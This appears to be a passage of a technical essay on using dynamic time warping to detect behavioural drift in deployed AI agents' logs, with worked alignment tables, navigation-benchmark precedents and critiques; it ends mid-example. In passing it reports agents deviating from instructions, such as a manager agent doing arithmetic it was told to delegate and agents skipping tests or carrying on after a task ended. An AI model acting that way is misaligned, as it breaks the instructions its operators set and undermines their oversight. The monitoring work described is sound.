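# Dynamic time warping for detecting drift in the logs of deployed AI agents

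## Agent logs, behavioural drift and the problem of comparing runs

Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures how far apart two sequences are when one may run faster or slower than the other. It stretches or compresses their time axes to match them as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. Speech researchers adopted it in the 1970s because two people rarely take the same time to say the same word. The logs of AI agents present a similar problem. An agent that did a job in twelve steps last month may take fifteen today, and its operator wants to know whether the agent has changed or whether runs simply vary that much. DTW and a family of similarity measures that mathematicians have derived from it are candidates for answering that question. Nobody seems to have published a test of DTW on the logs of a deployed agent whose behaviour had changed in a known way, so most of the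 evidence comes from similar kinds of data or follows from the mathematics.

### What an agent's log holds

In an AI agent, a language model works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a file editor or command line carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again until it gives a final answer or hits a limit. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines agents in much the same way. Engineers call the software around the model the harness, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines it as everything in the agent except the model. Among other things, the harness controls what text the model sees, which tools the model may call, where the agent stores its state and when a run may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026).

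Coding agents keep fairly detailed logs by default. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both programs log the user's messages, the model's visible text, every tool call with its arguments, and every result, each with a timestamp. They also log the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each call to the model. The model's reasoning is logged too, but encrypted, so an analyst can see that the model reasoned but can't read what it wrote.

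A trace, from here on, is the ordered record of one agent run: model calls, tool calls, results, times and token counts. Ayyad and colleagues print a three-step example in which an agent opens a file that a bug report mentions, corrects a comparison operator and runs the tests. With a search in front, and with invented numbers of a realistic size, it looks like this:

| Step | Action | Result | Output tokens | Seconds in the tool |
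|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search the code for the function in the bug report | two files | 140 | 0.2 |
| 2 | read one of the files | its contents | 90 | 0.1 |
| 3 | edit the comparison operator | confirmation | 260 | 0.1 |
| 4 | test the corrected code | all tests pass | 110 | 14 |

Real traces vary widely in length. In the agents that Zhu and colleagues studied, a request led to 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median was 2, and about one request in ten led to 30 or more. The labels in a log can also mislead. *TraceDance* (2026), which describes a system for building tests out of real agent sessions, reports that users wrote 74.8% of the inputs that reached the model under the user's name in Claude Code, and 30.8% in another agent, OpenClaw. The harness wrote the rest, which consisted of reminders, instructions and scheduled prompts. A new version of the harness can therefore lengthen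 a trace even if the model does nothing differently.

### Turning a trace into a sequence

The simplest encoding gives each step one symbol, usually the name of the tool. The trace above becomes `search read edit test`, and a program can compare two steps by checking whether their symbols are equal. This discards the details of each call, such as the file, the search terms or the size of the edit. It can also hide what kind of step the agent took, because agents do most of their work through a few general tools. Zhu and colleagues found that three tools made up over 80% of calls in Claude Code and 95% in Codex, with command execution the most common in both. If an agent both searches and tests through the command line, its trace becomes `Bash Read Edit Bash`, with the same symbol for searching and testing.

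Sorting actions by purpose fixes this, but it requires either manual work or a model whose labels can vary. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, sorted the actions in 120 traces from three coding agents into eight categories, such as search, generate fix and run tests. They labelled actions by hand when the tool's name did not settle the category, and dropped the 8.3% that fitted nowhere. A language model can do the labelling at scale, but less consistently. When Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, had one model label identical reasoning text twice, the two sets of labels matched a little over 80% of the time, so nearly a fifth of the labels could change even when the text did not.

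Embeddings keep more of the content. An embedding model turns text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Ayyad and colleagues joined each step's action and result into one string and embedded it as 768 numbers, so a trace of *T* steps becomes a *T* × 768 table. The mismatch between two steps is then a distance instead of a yes or no. *Divergent Paths* (2026) embeds actions and results separately and leaves out the model's reasoning, which added no useful signal in its experiments.

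The main drawback of embeddings is that the analyst has less control over what counts as similar. Two vectors can be close because both steps contain the word "passed" or name the same software project, so Ayyad and colleagues removed such words first to make the distances reflect what the agent did. Averaging the step vectors into one also discards the order of the steps, which may or may not matter. Ayyad and colleagues wanted to choose which benchmark tasks to rerun after an update, and for that purpose a summary built from the average, the spread and the first, middle and last steps did at least as well as the full sequence.

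A log can also be reduced to one number per step, such as output tokens or seconds. These series take little space to store and resemble the signals for which engineers first used DTW. But in a series of durations, a 14-second test run and a 14-second download become the same point. Durations are also heavily skewed. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, tool calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls and took 85% of the total tool time, so one slow build can outweigh the rest of a run in any sum of differences. Input tokens at each step include the earlier conversation, and the median step in Claude Code had about 126,000 old tokens and 857 new ones. A series of input tokens therefore mostly rises with the length of the history, which can make two unrelated runs look alike.

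The choice of encoding often depends on what the log keeps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft industry standard for such records, has fields for the agent's version, the model and the token counts, but makes recording message text opt-in and warns that it is likely to contain personal data. SyFI's *TraceLab*, the public pool that grew out of the collection by Zhu and colleagues, held 665,453 steps by July 2026. For each step it keeps tool names, token counts, sizes and timings, but removes all text. Without the text, researchers cannot compute embeddings and can only encode runs as symbols or numbers.

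### Steps in a run and days in a deployment

A "behaviour time series" can be either the sequence of steps inside a single run, indexed by step number, or a daily metric for a whole deployment, such as the share of tasks completed or the number of steps taken. Monitoring advice tends to be about the daily metric. For example, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* tells operators to track how often an agent uses each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it uses and how often it hands a case to a human.

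Within a run, the step number means little by itself, so DTW can reasonably match step 5 of one run with step 7 of another if the agent was reading the same file at both points. In a daily series the date matters, and an alignment that is free to match 3 March with 9 March can hide when a change began, which is what the operator wants to find. From here on, DTW means the alignment of steps within runs unless a passage names the daily series.

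An operator can combine dynamic time warping with drift detection. Dynamic time warping aligns each new run with a set of reference runs and measures how far it lies from them. The operator then plots the daily average of those distances, and changes in that average trigger the alarm.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change in how a deployed agent behaves on comparable tasks. With *x* for the task and *y* for the trace, the agent has drifted if

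$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

and the difference persists. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) uses the term "concept drift" for a change of this form, where the response to the same input shifts, and "data drift" for a change in *P*(*x*), the mix of inputs.

The model is the most familiar source of drift. Providers update hosted models without changing their address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, so a customer's agent can change even when the customer has changed nothing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an example from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Prompts and retrieved documents also change, and *Risk-based test framework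 for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that these changes may not appear in the product's own code.

The harness can matter a great deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on the benchmark SWE-Bench Mobile in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another. On 50 tasks, that is one success against six, so the sixfold ratio is uncertain even if the direction is right. Memory is also part of the harness, and *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that stored memories can alter the parameters an agent passes to its tools. A sequence of tool names would not show this change, because the tool's name stays the same. The tools can also change. The test set in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) includes 107 real changes from software registries and changelogs, and its categories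 of change include new web addresses and new authentication rules.

Unlike the other causes, a change in workload can alter the logs without any change in how the agent behaves. If users start bringing harder bugs, traces get longer even though the agent treats any given bug as it did before. The agent has not drifted in the sense above, but a comparison that ignores which tasks the runs were for will still raise an alarm. AWS lists failing to separate shifts in input from shifts in behaviour as a common mistake, because it leads teams to fix the wrong thing.

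Outcomes are easier to count than traces are to compare, but counting outcomes can miss drift. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change, which monitoring the approval rate alone would not detect. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple outcome statistic, the probability that two consecutive versions of an agent choose different types of outcome, such as answering or escalating, for the same request. It acknowledges that the statistic cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the outcome type stays the same, and that a difference may be an improvement.

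Drift is a lasting change across runs, such as a sustained doubling in the share of runs that loop on the same kinds of task, so a single looping run is not evidence of it. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem of detecting individual bad runs. It trains a detector to assess each trace alone for signs that the agent failed, looped or carried on after the task was over. The literature does not use the term "drift" consistently. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for one run that strays from its task, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "drift" for the ordinary variation between repeated answers.

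Runs of an unchanged agent can vary considerably. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David ran a toy calculator built from three agents 290 times with the same specification and the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. Some runs called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. In most runs the manager agent did arithmetic itself, although its instructions told it only to delegate. The distance usually found between runs of an unchanged agent is the noise floor, and any claim of drift has to rest on a distance that exceeds it. Comparisons of outcome statistics also have to allow for ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* quotes figures from Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which one version of a model gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they asked again.

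### Comparing two runs

The most direct way to compare two sequences is in lockstep: step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2 and so on, with no shifting. *Experimental Comparison of Representation Methods and Distance Measures for Time Series Data* (2010) sets such measures against elastic ones like DTW, which may match one point with several. Lockstep measures work only on sequences of equal length, as *ABBA* (2020) notes, and agent runs rarely oblige. One can cut the longer trace or pad the shorter, but a worse problem remains. Suppose the agent's first search finds nothing and it searches again:

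```
run A:  search  read    edit  test
run B:  search  search  read  edit  test
```

Suppose one run logs search, read, edit and test, and a second logs the same steps with an extra search at the start. Lockstep comparison, which pairs steps by position, matches only the first search. It then pairs read with search, edit with read and test with edit, and leaves the last test unpaired. Three of the four pairs disagree, although the runs differ by only one search. In a fifty-step run, an extra step near the start shifts every step after it, so lockstep comparison finds later matches only where neighbouring steps happen to use the same tool. In logs full of `Bash` calls, that may happen often enough to make the method look better than it is.

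Fixed-window comparison avoids the problem by ignoring positions. It compares statistics, such as how often each tool is used, between two blocks of logs of preset length. AWS suggests a baseline of two to four weeks, updated with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. In the example, the share of searches rises from 25% to 40%, but among thousands of runs this change would be hard to see unless many of them had the extra search too. The method also misses changes in the order of calls. The run `search edit read test` has the same counts as run A, although the agent edited the file before reading it.

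DTW can match the one search in run A with both searches in run B, so the total mismatch between the runs is zero. The edit distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, is 1. Which result is better depends on whether the second search was an accident of that run or an early sign that the agent has become worse at searching.

Runs can be compared in four ways. The first is to align them elastically, as Fang and colleagues do when they apply DTW to reasoning steps, so that normal differences in pace between runs of the same task don't count as drift. The second is to penalise every stretch, because repetition and delay may themselves be the drift. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) applies edit distances of this kind to agents' paths. The third, more statistical approach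 is to compare whole populations of runs, using a positive-definite kernel (a similarity function that equals an inner product in some feature space) built from alignments. The fourth and simplest is to use windows and counts, which take little compute and are easy to explain but ignore order.

The disagreement is about whether a change of pace is noise or the drift one is trying to detect, and whether the order of steps carries information about drift that counts lose. It is also about whether distances between pairs of runs can show drift at all, or only the spread of many runs can, and how many runs each method needs to distinguish a changed agent from ordinary variation between runs.

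## The case for elastic alignment: runs of one task differ in pace

Supporters of elastic alignment want a comparison that ignores ordinary differences in pace between runs but still registers other differences. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) make this argument about conversations in *TRACER*, where they train a model to imitate customers who talk to a merchant's assistant and score how closely the simulated customer's interest rises and falls with a real customer's. They point out that a turn-by-turn comparison can penalise matching changes of mind just because they come at a different pace.

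Runs of one agent task differ in pace unevenly. A repeated search, for example, lengthens a run in one place, so rescaling the whole trace by a single factor will not correct it. Speech researchers met this problem first. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, start from the fact that a change in speaking rate distorts a recording unevenly. Some early recognisers rescaled the whole recording by one factor, which cannot undo such distortion. On spoken Japanese digits, this method got about 0.8% of words wrong, while elastic matching had got 0.2% wrong in an earlier experiment on the same kind of words.

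### How the algorithm works

Take two traces, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_m$. DTW needs a local cost $c(i,j)$, which is the price of matching step $i$ of one trace with step $j$ of the other. It can be 0 for the same tool and 1 for different tools, or the distance between two embeddings. A warping path is a list of matched pairs $(i,j)$, and it has to obey three rules, which *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives in their usual form:

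- **Boundary:** the path starts at $(1,1)$ and ends at $(n,m)$, so the two first steps match each other and so do the two last steps.
- **Monotonicity:** neither index ever goes down, so the alignment cannot reverse the order of steps.
- **Continuity:** each index rises by at most one at a time, so the alignment cannot skip a step.

One step may therefore match several, but every step has to match something. The cost of a path $P$ is the sum of the local costs of its pairs, and the DTW distance is the lowest cost that any path can achieve:

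$$\text{DTW}(a,b) = \min_{P} \sum_{(i,j)\in P} c(i,j)$$

Trying every path is hopeless, since two 30-step runs have more than $10^{21}$ of them. The algorithm fills in a table instead. Its entry $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ steps of one trace with the first $j$ steps of the other:

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min(\text{above},\ \text{left},\ \text{diagonal})$$

Here "above" is the entry $D(i-1,j)$, "left" is the entry $D(i,j-1)$, and "diagonal" is the entry $D(i-1,j-1)$. The rule works because a path can enter a cell from only these three neighbours, and the table already holds the smallest cumulative distance to each of them. The calculation starts with $D(1,1)=c(1,1)$. The other cells in the first row and column have only one earlier neighbour, so they need no comparison. The last cell, $D(n,m)$, is the DTW distance.

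To find the path, the program starts at the last cell and repeatedly steps back to the neighbour that supplied the minimum, until it reaches $(1,1)$. This is called backtracking. DTW therefore gives both a distance and the alignment that produces it (Giorgino, 2009, *Computing and Visualizing Dynamic Time Warping Alignments in R*).

The table has $n \times m$ cells and each needs a few operations, so the running time is $O(nm)$. Comparing two 30-step runs fills 900 cells. Most agent runs are shorter than 30 steps, so a single comparison is rarely too slow. Many programs confine the path to a band around the table's diagonal, which saves time and prevents extreme stretching.

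For traces of equal length, lockstep comparison follows the diagonal path through the alignment matrix. *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (Holder, Middlehurst and Bagnall, 2022) illustrates this with a worked table. DTW uses the path with the smallest total distance, which may be the diagonal, so it never gives a larger distance than lockstep when both measure the distance between individual points in the same way. It therefore helps to detect drift only if it reduces the distance between runs of an unchanged agent by more than it reduces the distance between old and new behaviour.

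### A worked example

Let S stand for search, R for read, E for edit, W for write and T for test. Run A is the four-step repair from the previous section. In run B the agent searches twice, then writes the whole file again instead of editing one line, as it would have earlier.

```
run A:  S R E T
run B:  S S R W T
```

The table below shows $D$ when the distance between two steps is 0 if they use the same tool and 1 if they use different tools. Rows are the steps of run A, columns are the steps of run B, and the best path is in bold.

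| | S | S | R | W | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | **0** | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 |
| T | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **1** |

In the cell for E and W, the tools differ, so the local cost is 1. The neighbours above and to the left both hold 1 and the diagonal neighbour holds 0, so the cell's value is 1 + 0 = 1. The bottom right cell is also 1, which is the DTW distance between the runs.

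Backtracking from that corner gives the pairs S–S, S–S, R–R, E–W and T–T. As before, the extra search adds nothing to the distance. Only E–W does, which identifies the substituted tool. Lockstep comparison finds three mismatches in the first four steps, the same number as when the extra search was the only difference, so its count does not reveal the new tool.

### Dividing by length

Long traces have more room for mismatches, so raw DTW distances are hard to compare across tasks. One mismatch in a five-step run is arguably as large a difference as ten in a fifty-step run, and dividing the distance by the length of the longer trace gives 0.2 for both. Runs A and B are 0.2 apart on this scale.

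Other divisors are also in use. *SALA* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of pairs in the best path, which is also five here. Sakoe and Chiba count diagonal moves twice and divide by the sum of the two lengths, which gives 2/9, or about 0.22. A diagonal move advances both traces at once, so counting it twice gives every path the same total weight, $n+m$, and the divisor doesn't depend on which path is best. Dividing by the length of a reference trace gives 1/4 if run A is the reference and 1/5 if run B is, so the result depends on which run came first in the comparison.

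The choice of divisor can matter a good deal for monitoring. Suppose the agent in run B had searched 22 times instead of twice. The DTW total would still be 1, because repeats of a matching step add nothing to it, but the longer trace would now have 25 steps and the normalised distance would fall from 0.2 to 0.04. An agent stuck on its first step would therefore look closer to normal. Dividing by the length of a fixed reference run keeps the distance at 0.25 in both cases, so the extra searches don't lower it, though they don't raise it either.

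### Order that counts cannot see

In the run `R E T`, an agent reads a file, edits it and tests the result. In the run `R T E`, the agent tests before editing, so its edit goes untested. Both runs use each tool once, but the DTW distance between them is 2, or 0.67 after division by length. An alignment that preserves order cannot match both the edits and the tests, because those matches would cross.

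A coding agent that stops checking its work after the final edit has become worse in a way its operator would want to know about, but its tool frequencies could stay the same. For drift of this kind, that is probably the strongest reason to prefer alignment to counts.

DTW can also penalize changes of order that make no difference. If an agent reads two unrelated files, it hardly matters which comes first. Swapping the two reads adds nothing to the DTW distance if the local cost compares only tool names, but if it also compares file names, the swap adds as much as swapping the edit and the test. DTW does not account for which steps depend on one another, so that information has to come from the local cost or the choice of reference runs.

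### The precedent in navigation

Researchers already score one kind of AI agent with DTW as a matter of routine. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent receives a written instruction and has to find its way through an unfamiliar building, usually a simulated one. The benchmarks supply a reference route with each instruction. The obvious test is whether the agent stops near the goal, but an agent can pass it after ignoring most of what the instruction asked for. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, therefore proposed a score for the whole route, normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW):

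$$\text{nDTW}(R,Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\cdot d}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the reference route, $|R|$ is the number of points on it, and $Q$ is the agent's route. The local cost is the distance between two positions, and $d$ is the distance from the goal at which a run counts as a success, 3 metres in the buildings they used. The exponential turns a distance into a score between 0 and 1. If both routes have the same number of points, the score is exp(−1/3), or 0.72, when the agent is always 1 metre off, and 0.37 when it is always 3 metres off. A companion score, success weighted by nDTW (SDTW), equals nDTW when the agent reaches the goal and 0 when it doesn't.

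Ilharco and colleagues describe nDTW as insensitive to how densely the points lie along a route, which holds if the density of both routes changes together. If only the agent's positions become twice as dense, the sum of mismatches roughly doubles while $|R|$ stays the same, and the score of the 1-metre example drops from 0.72 to about 0.51. The same could happen with a tool-using agent if an update to its harness splits what used to be one logged step into two.

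To test whether the score matches human judgement, Ilharco and colleagues generated random routes on a grid of 15 × 15 points. Across 505 sets, nine people saw five routes next to a reference route and ranked the five by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow the reference. For each set, the researchers checked whether the DTW score or another measure correlated better with the human ranking. They compared nDTW with measures that apply to any run, and SDTW with measures that are zero for failed runs.

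| Rival measure | What it looks at | DTW score agreed better | Rival agreed better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | length of the agent's route | 242 | 17 |
| Navigation error | distance between the two end points | 254 | 9 |
| Average deviation | mean distance of the agent from the reference route | 254 | 12 |
| Coverage weighted by length score | how much of the reference route the agent covered, and route length | 162 | 46 |
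| Success weighted by edit distance | exact matches between single moves | 213 | 26 |

Every one of these results is far beyond chance on a sign test, although the test treats the sets as independent and nine people supplied all the rankings. Several of the competing metrics were also easy to beat. Path length and navigation error ignore the route, which is what the raters were asked to judge. Average deviation gives a perfect score of zero to an agent that never leaves the starting point.

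The coverage score is a stronger competitor. Like nDTW, it uses distances in space, but it ignores the order in which the agent visits places. An agent that should go from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a* gets the same coverage score if it visits *c* before *b*. The DTW score still did better in 162 of the 208 sets without a tie, about 78%. This is the best evidence in the study that order matters to people.

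DTW's win over edit distance is weaker evidence for elastic alignment than it seems, because the two measures also score mismatches differently. The edit-distance measure gives no credit for a near miss, so an agent that walks half a metre to the side of the route scores as badly as one in another room, whereas DTW measured the gap in metres. The study doesn't show how much of DTW's advantage came from this graded local cost and how much from free stretching. The graded cost disappears in traces of bare tool names, where every mismatch has a cost of 1.

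Ilharco and colleagues also used nDTW to train agents. They rewarded one agent at each move for getting closer to the goal, and the other for raising its nDTW score. On Room-to-Room, a benchmark with direct routes, the nDTW reward raised the average nDTW score from 54.4% to 58.3%, while the success rate was almost unchanged (44.4% compared with 43.7%). On Room-for-Room, where routes wind and sometimes return to the start, nDTW rose from 26.9% to 30.4% and the success rate again barely changed. An agent usually improves on the measure it is trained on, but the coverage score also rose, by 4.0 points on Room-to-Room and 2.0 on Room-for-Room. The two agents also received different rewards at the end of a run, so the gain may not be due to nDTW alone.

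### The metric in 2026

Both scores are still standard. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the field's usual measures, with the same formulas. Researchers have also begun to apply nDTW to general-purpose models. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra three times on 100 navigation tasks, with no training for navigation. They ran it inside Codex, a program that developers use for coding, so the set-up is fairly close to that of a deployed tool-using agent.

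At the highest reasoning setting, the model reached the goal in 81.3% of runs. Among successful runs, the median nDTW was between 90.3% and 91.0% in each of the three rounds, so a typical successful run followed the reference route closely. But 22 of the 244 successful runs, about 9%, scored below 50%. In one of them, the model stopped 0.7 metres from the goal and scored 27.5%. It had walked into a bedroom, checked whether its route matched the instruction, gone back to the kitchen and found the right room.

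A success rate would have hidden that detour, which is a fair point in DTW's favour. But the low score doesn't show whether the detour was a fault. Noticing a mistake and going back is good behaviour, and the distance alone cannot distinguish it from aimless wandering. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) acknowledges that nDTW also penalises valid alternative routes to the same destination, so it reports the distance between end points alongside nDTW in every main comparison.

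Average nDTW can also rise because more runs reach the goal, even if the agent follows the route no more closely. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* that their training method raised nDTW from 62.4 to 70.6 on a benchmark of long routes. They conclude that the model had become better at following the route, not merely at reaching the goal. But the success rate in the same comparison rose from 54.7% to 72.4%, and a run that ends in the wrong place tends to score badly on nDTW, so some of the gain probably came from more runs reaching the goal. Dai and colleagues compare nDTW among successful runs only, which comes closer to separating the two effects. An operator who watches a coding agent's average DTW distance would face the same ambiguity whenever the agent's failure rate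 changed.

### The argument for deployed agents

Proponents of applying DTW to deployed agents assume that runs of an unchanged agent on similar tasks differ mainly in how often the agent repeats a step and how long it stays in each phase of the work, and much less in which steps it takes and in what order. If so, DTW removes most of the ordinary variation between runs, which makes smaller changes in behaviour easier to detect.

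The assumption needs to be tested, and it may well hold for some agents but not others. There are reasons to doubt it. In the calculator experiment by Fournier and colleagues, an unchanged agent sometimes called a tool that the formula did not require, so its runs differed in what it did, not in pace. The detours that Dai and colleagues recorded came from one model on a fixed set of tasks. DTW would not compensate for either kind of variation.

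Work outside navigation gives the case some indirect support. Ji and colleagues use DTW to choose which solved problems to show a language model before it attempts a new one. They write each problem as a sequence of reasoning operations, such as "arithmetic" or "algebra", embed the descriptions of the operations, and look for solved problems whose sequences align well with the new one's. When they replaced DTW with exact matching from the first operation onwards, average accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 0.6 percentage points with one model and 1.8 with another. That is a modest gain over a weak alternative, since exact matching stops at the first difference. It suggests that tolerating different ways of dividing up the work is useful, but edit distance would provide some of that tolerance too. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025)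 uses DTW to measure how closely agents imitate human players, with separate distances for the situations they encounter and the actions they take. An operator could separate tool results from tool calls in the same way, to see whether the tools or the agent had changed.

The warping path is the other argument for elastic alignment. It shows which steps failed to match, whereas a single drift score leaves the operator to find the cause. Chen and colleagues use the path in training. For each turn of a simulated conversation, they calculate a deviation by averaging its differences from the real turns that the path matched with it. They then add the deviations of later turns, giving less weight to those further ahead, and use the total to adjust how strongly the model learns from each turn. An operator could more simply count the mismatched pairs over many runs. If E–W appeared in 2% of alignments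 in May and 40% in June, the operator would know that the agent had begun to overwrite files and which runs to open.

Alignment would also improve some comparisons that don't use it now. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the tool names in repeated runs by edit distance, which tolerates an extra step, but it compares the arguments of the calls in lockstep. When two runs call different tools at the same step number, the agreement for that step is zero. One extra search at the start can therefore make all later arguments look inconsistent, even if they are identical. Matching the steps with a warping path before comparing their arguments would avoid this.

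The path is less dependable than the distance because several paths can tie. For `R E T` and `R T E`, five different paths have the minimum cost of 2. One pairs E with T and T with E, so it looks like two substitutions. Another matches the edit in one run to the edit in the other and counts an extra test before it and a missing test after it, which is closer to what happened. The program's tie-breaking rule determines which path the operator sees. Costs of 0 and 1 produce many ties, more than graded costs do, so a tally of mismatched pairs from bare tool names needs some caution.

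### What navigation has and a deployed agent usually lacks

The success of nDTW depends on two things that the benchmarks supply, a reference route and a physical distance between steps.

A deployed agent seldom has a reference sequence of tool calls. Nobody has written down the correct one for a bug that a user reported this morning, and dozens may be acceptable. Where a correct sequence does exist, researchers can score runs against it. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with a "gold" trace, using edit distance rather than DTW. Its reward is exp(−*d*), where *d* is the edit distance, not divided by length. Run B, with one extra search and one changed tool, would have a distance of 2 from run A and a reward of 0.14, the same as a fifty-step run with two differences.

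Without a gold trace, an operator can use earlier runs as the reference. Chen and colleagues do something similar to evaluate their simulated customers. They sort 3,866 real conversations into 762 groups, each covering similar customers of one merchant, and compare simulated and real conversations within each group. This avoids making any single conversation the standard and keeps the natural variation within a group visible. Having several references also helps when a task has more than one valid route, since a new run only needs to resemble one of them.

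A low nDTW score indicates that the agent departed from its instructions, but a large distance from last month's runs shows only that its behavior has changed, possibly for the better. Past runs also have to come from comparable tasks. A navigation benchmark can repeat the same 100 tasks after every update, but users of a deployed agent bring new ones each day. The operator has to either group similar requests, accepting some error in the grouping, or run a fixed batch of test tasks on a schedule.

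The physical distance is harder to replace. Everyone measures it the same way, and two metres is twice as far as one. Positions also change gradually. In the test by Dai and colleagues, one forward action moved the agent 0.25 metres, so matching a position to one a step too early or too late adds very little cost. Neighbouring steps in a tool trace can be as different as a search and an edit, so the result depends heavily on the costs the analyst assigns. *AgentLTL* sets them by hand, at 0 for an identical call, 0.5 for the same tool with different arguments and 1 for a different tool. These values are reasonable, but others would be too. Embeddings give graded costs automatically, but in units with no agreed meaning.

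In the worked example, the pair E–W has a local distance of 1 because the tool names differ. An analyst might set it to 0.5 because both tools change a file, which would halve the distance between the runs. If the agent made both changes through the command line and the log kept only the tool's name, the distance between the runs would be zero. Navigation researchers can use the 3-metre success threshold to set the scale of their score. Tool calls have no such threshold, so an operator can interpret a distance of 0.5 between runs only by measuring the noise floor with the same local distances.

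## The case against free warping: pace and repetition can be the change

An agent that used to read six files before each edit and now reads two has become faster, and perhaps more careless. Free warping, meaning DTW with no limit or penalty on stretching, treats this as a difference of pace and removes it. That suits an operator who is sure that pace is noise, but agents can also go wrong in how many times they do something or how late they do it. Most critics would keep the alignment and penalize the stretching.

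### When the DTW distance is zero

If aligning two steps adds 0 to the distance when they use the same tool and 1 when they use different tools, the DTW distance between two traces is zero exactly when the traces become identical after each run of consecutive identical steps is merged into one. For example, `S S R R R E` merges to `S R E`, so DTW misses the difference between those two traces. *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime* (Boneh, Golan and Kociumaka, 2026) uses this rule to construct pairs of sequences that are hard to compare.

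If the merged forms agree, both traces consist of the same stretches in the same order, differing only in length. Each stretch and its counterpart form a block of the table in which every cell has a local cost of 0. The path can cross each block and move diagonally from its last cell to the first cell of the next, so the total cost is zero.

If the distance is zero, some path matches only identical steps. Listing the shared tool for each pair along that path gives a sequence that can be made from either trace by repeating some of its steps on the spot. Such repeats don't change the merged form, so both traces have the same merged form as the list, and therefore as each other.

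A run that makes the same call fifty times in a row is thus at distance zero from a run that makes it once. *Dynamic Time Warping in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (Kuszmaul, 2019) gives a more striking example, which can be translated into tool calls. Suppose one agent reads once and then makes 49 edits, while another reads 49 times and then makes one edit. The distance between their traces is also zero, because both become `R E` when consecutive repeats are merged.

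How much this matters depends on the log. Coding agents rely on a few general tools, so a trace that keeps only tool names is likely to contain long stretches of one symbol. If an agent does everything through the command line, free warping reduces every trace to a single `Bash`, and the distance between any two runs is zero whatever they did.

DTW can still detect some loops. It does not merge a loop of two alternating steps, so if an agent edits and tests 25 times where it used to do so once, the DTW distance is 24, which is half the edit distance but still easy to notice. Repeats of a single step also add to the distance unless the other run contains the same step. Jain (2019) shows this in *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* with three short series. The distance between (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is zero, but the squared distance to (0, 2) is 1 from the shorter series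 and 2 from the longer one. Similarly, fifty web searches add 50 to the distance from a reference run that has none. Jain also proves that repeating a step never brings a series closer to another, provided the distance is not divided by the length.

DTW violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct way. For the runs `R`, `W` and `W W W W W`, the distance is 1 between the first two and 0 between the last two, but 5 between the first and the last. This complicates monitoring because two runs that DTW treats as identical can lie at very different distances from a third. An operator who averages over several reference runs may therefore get different results for the two.

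### Six reads or two

Suppose that an agent's runs on a certain task used to look like the first line below and now look like the second:

```
earlier run:  R R R R R R E
later run:    R R E
```

Both runs become `R E` when repeated steps are merged, so the DTW distance is 0. The edit distance is 4, because deleting four reads turns the earlier run into the later one. The example is realistic, since a fall in reads per edit was one sign of the 2026 regression in Claude Code.

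A DTW distance of zero between a run with six reads and a run with two may be correct. If the earlier agent read one long file in six pieces and the later one reads it in two larger pieces, little of interest has changed. But if the earlier agent read six files and the later one reads two, the later agent edits code with less knowledge of the code around it. Both cases produce the same traces if the traces contain only tool names.

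Adding the file name to each read separates them. Let R1 to R6 be reads of six different files, and let the later run read the first two:

```
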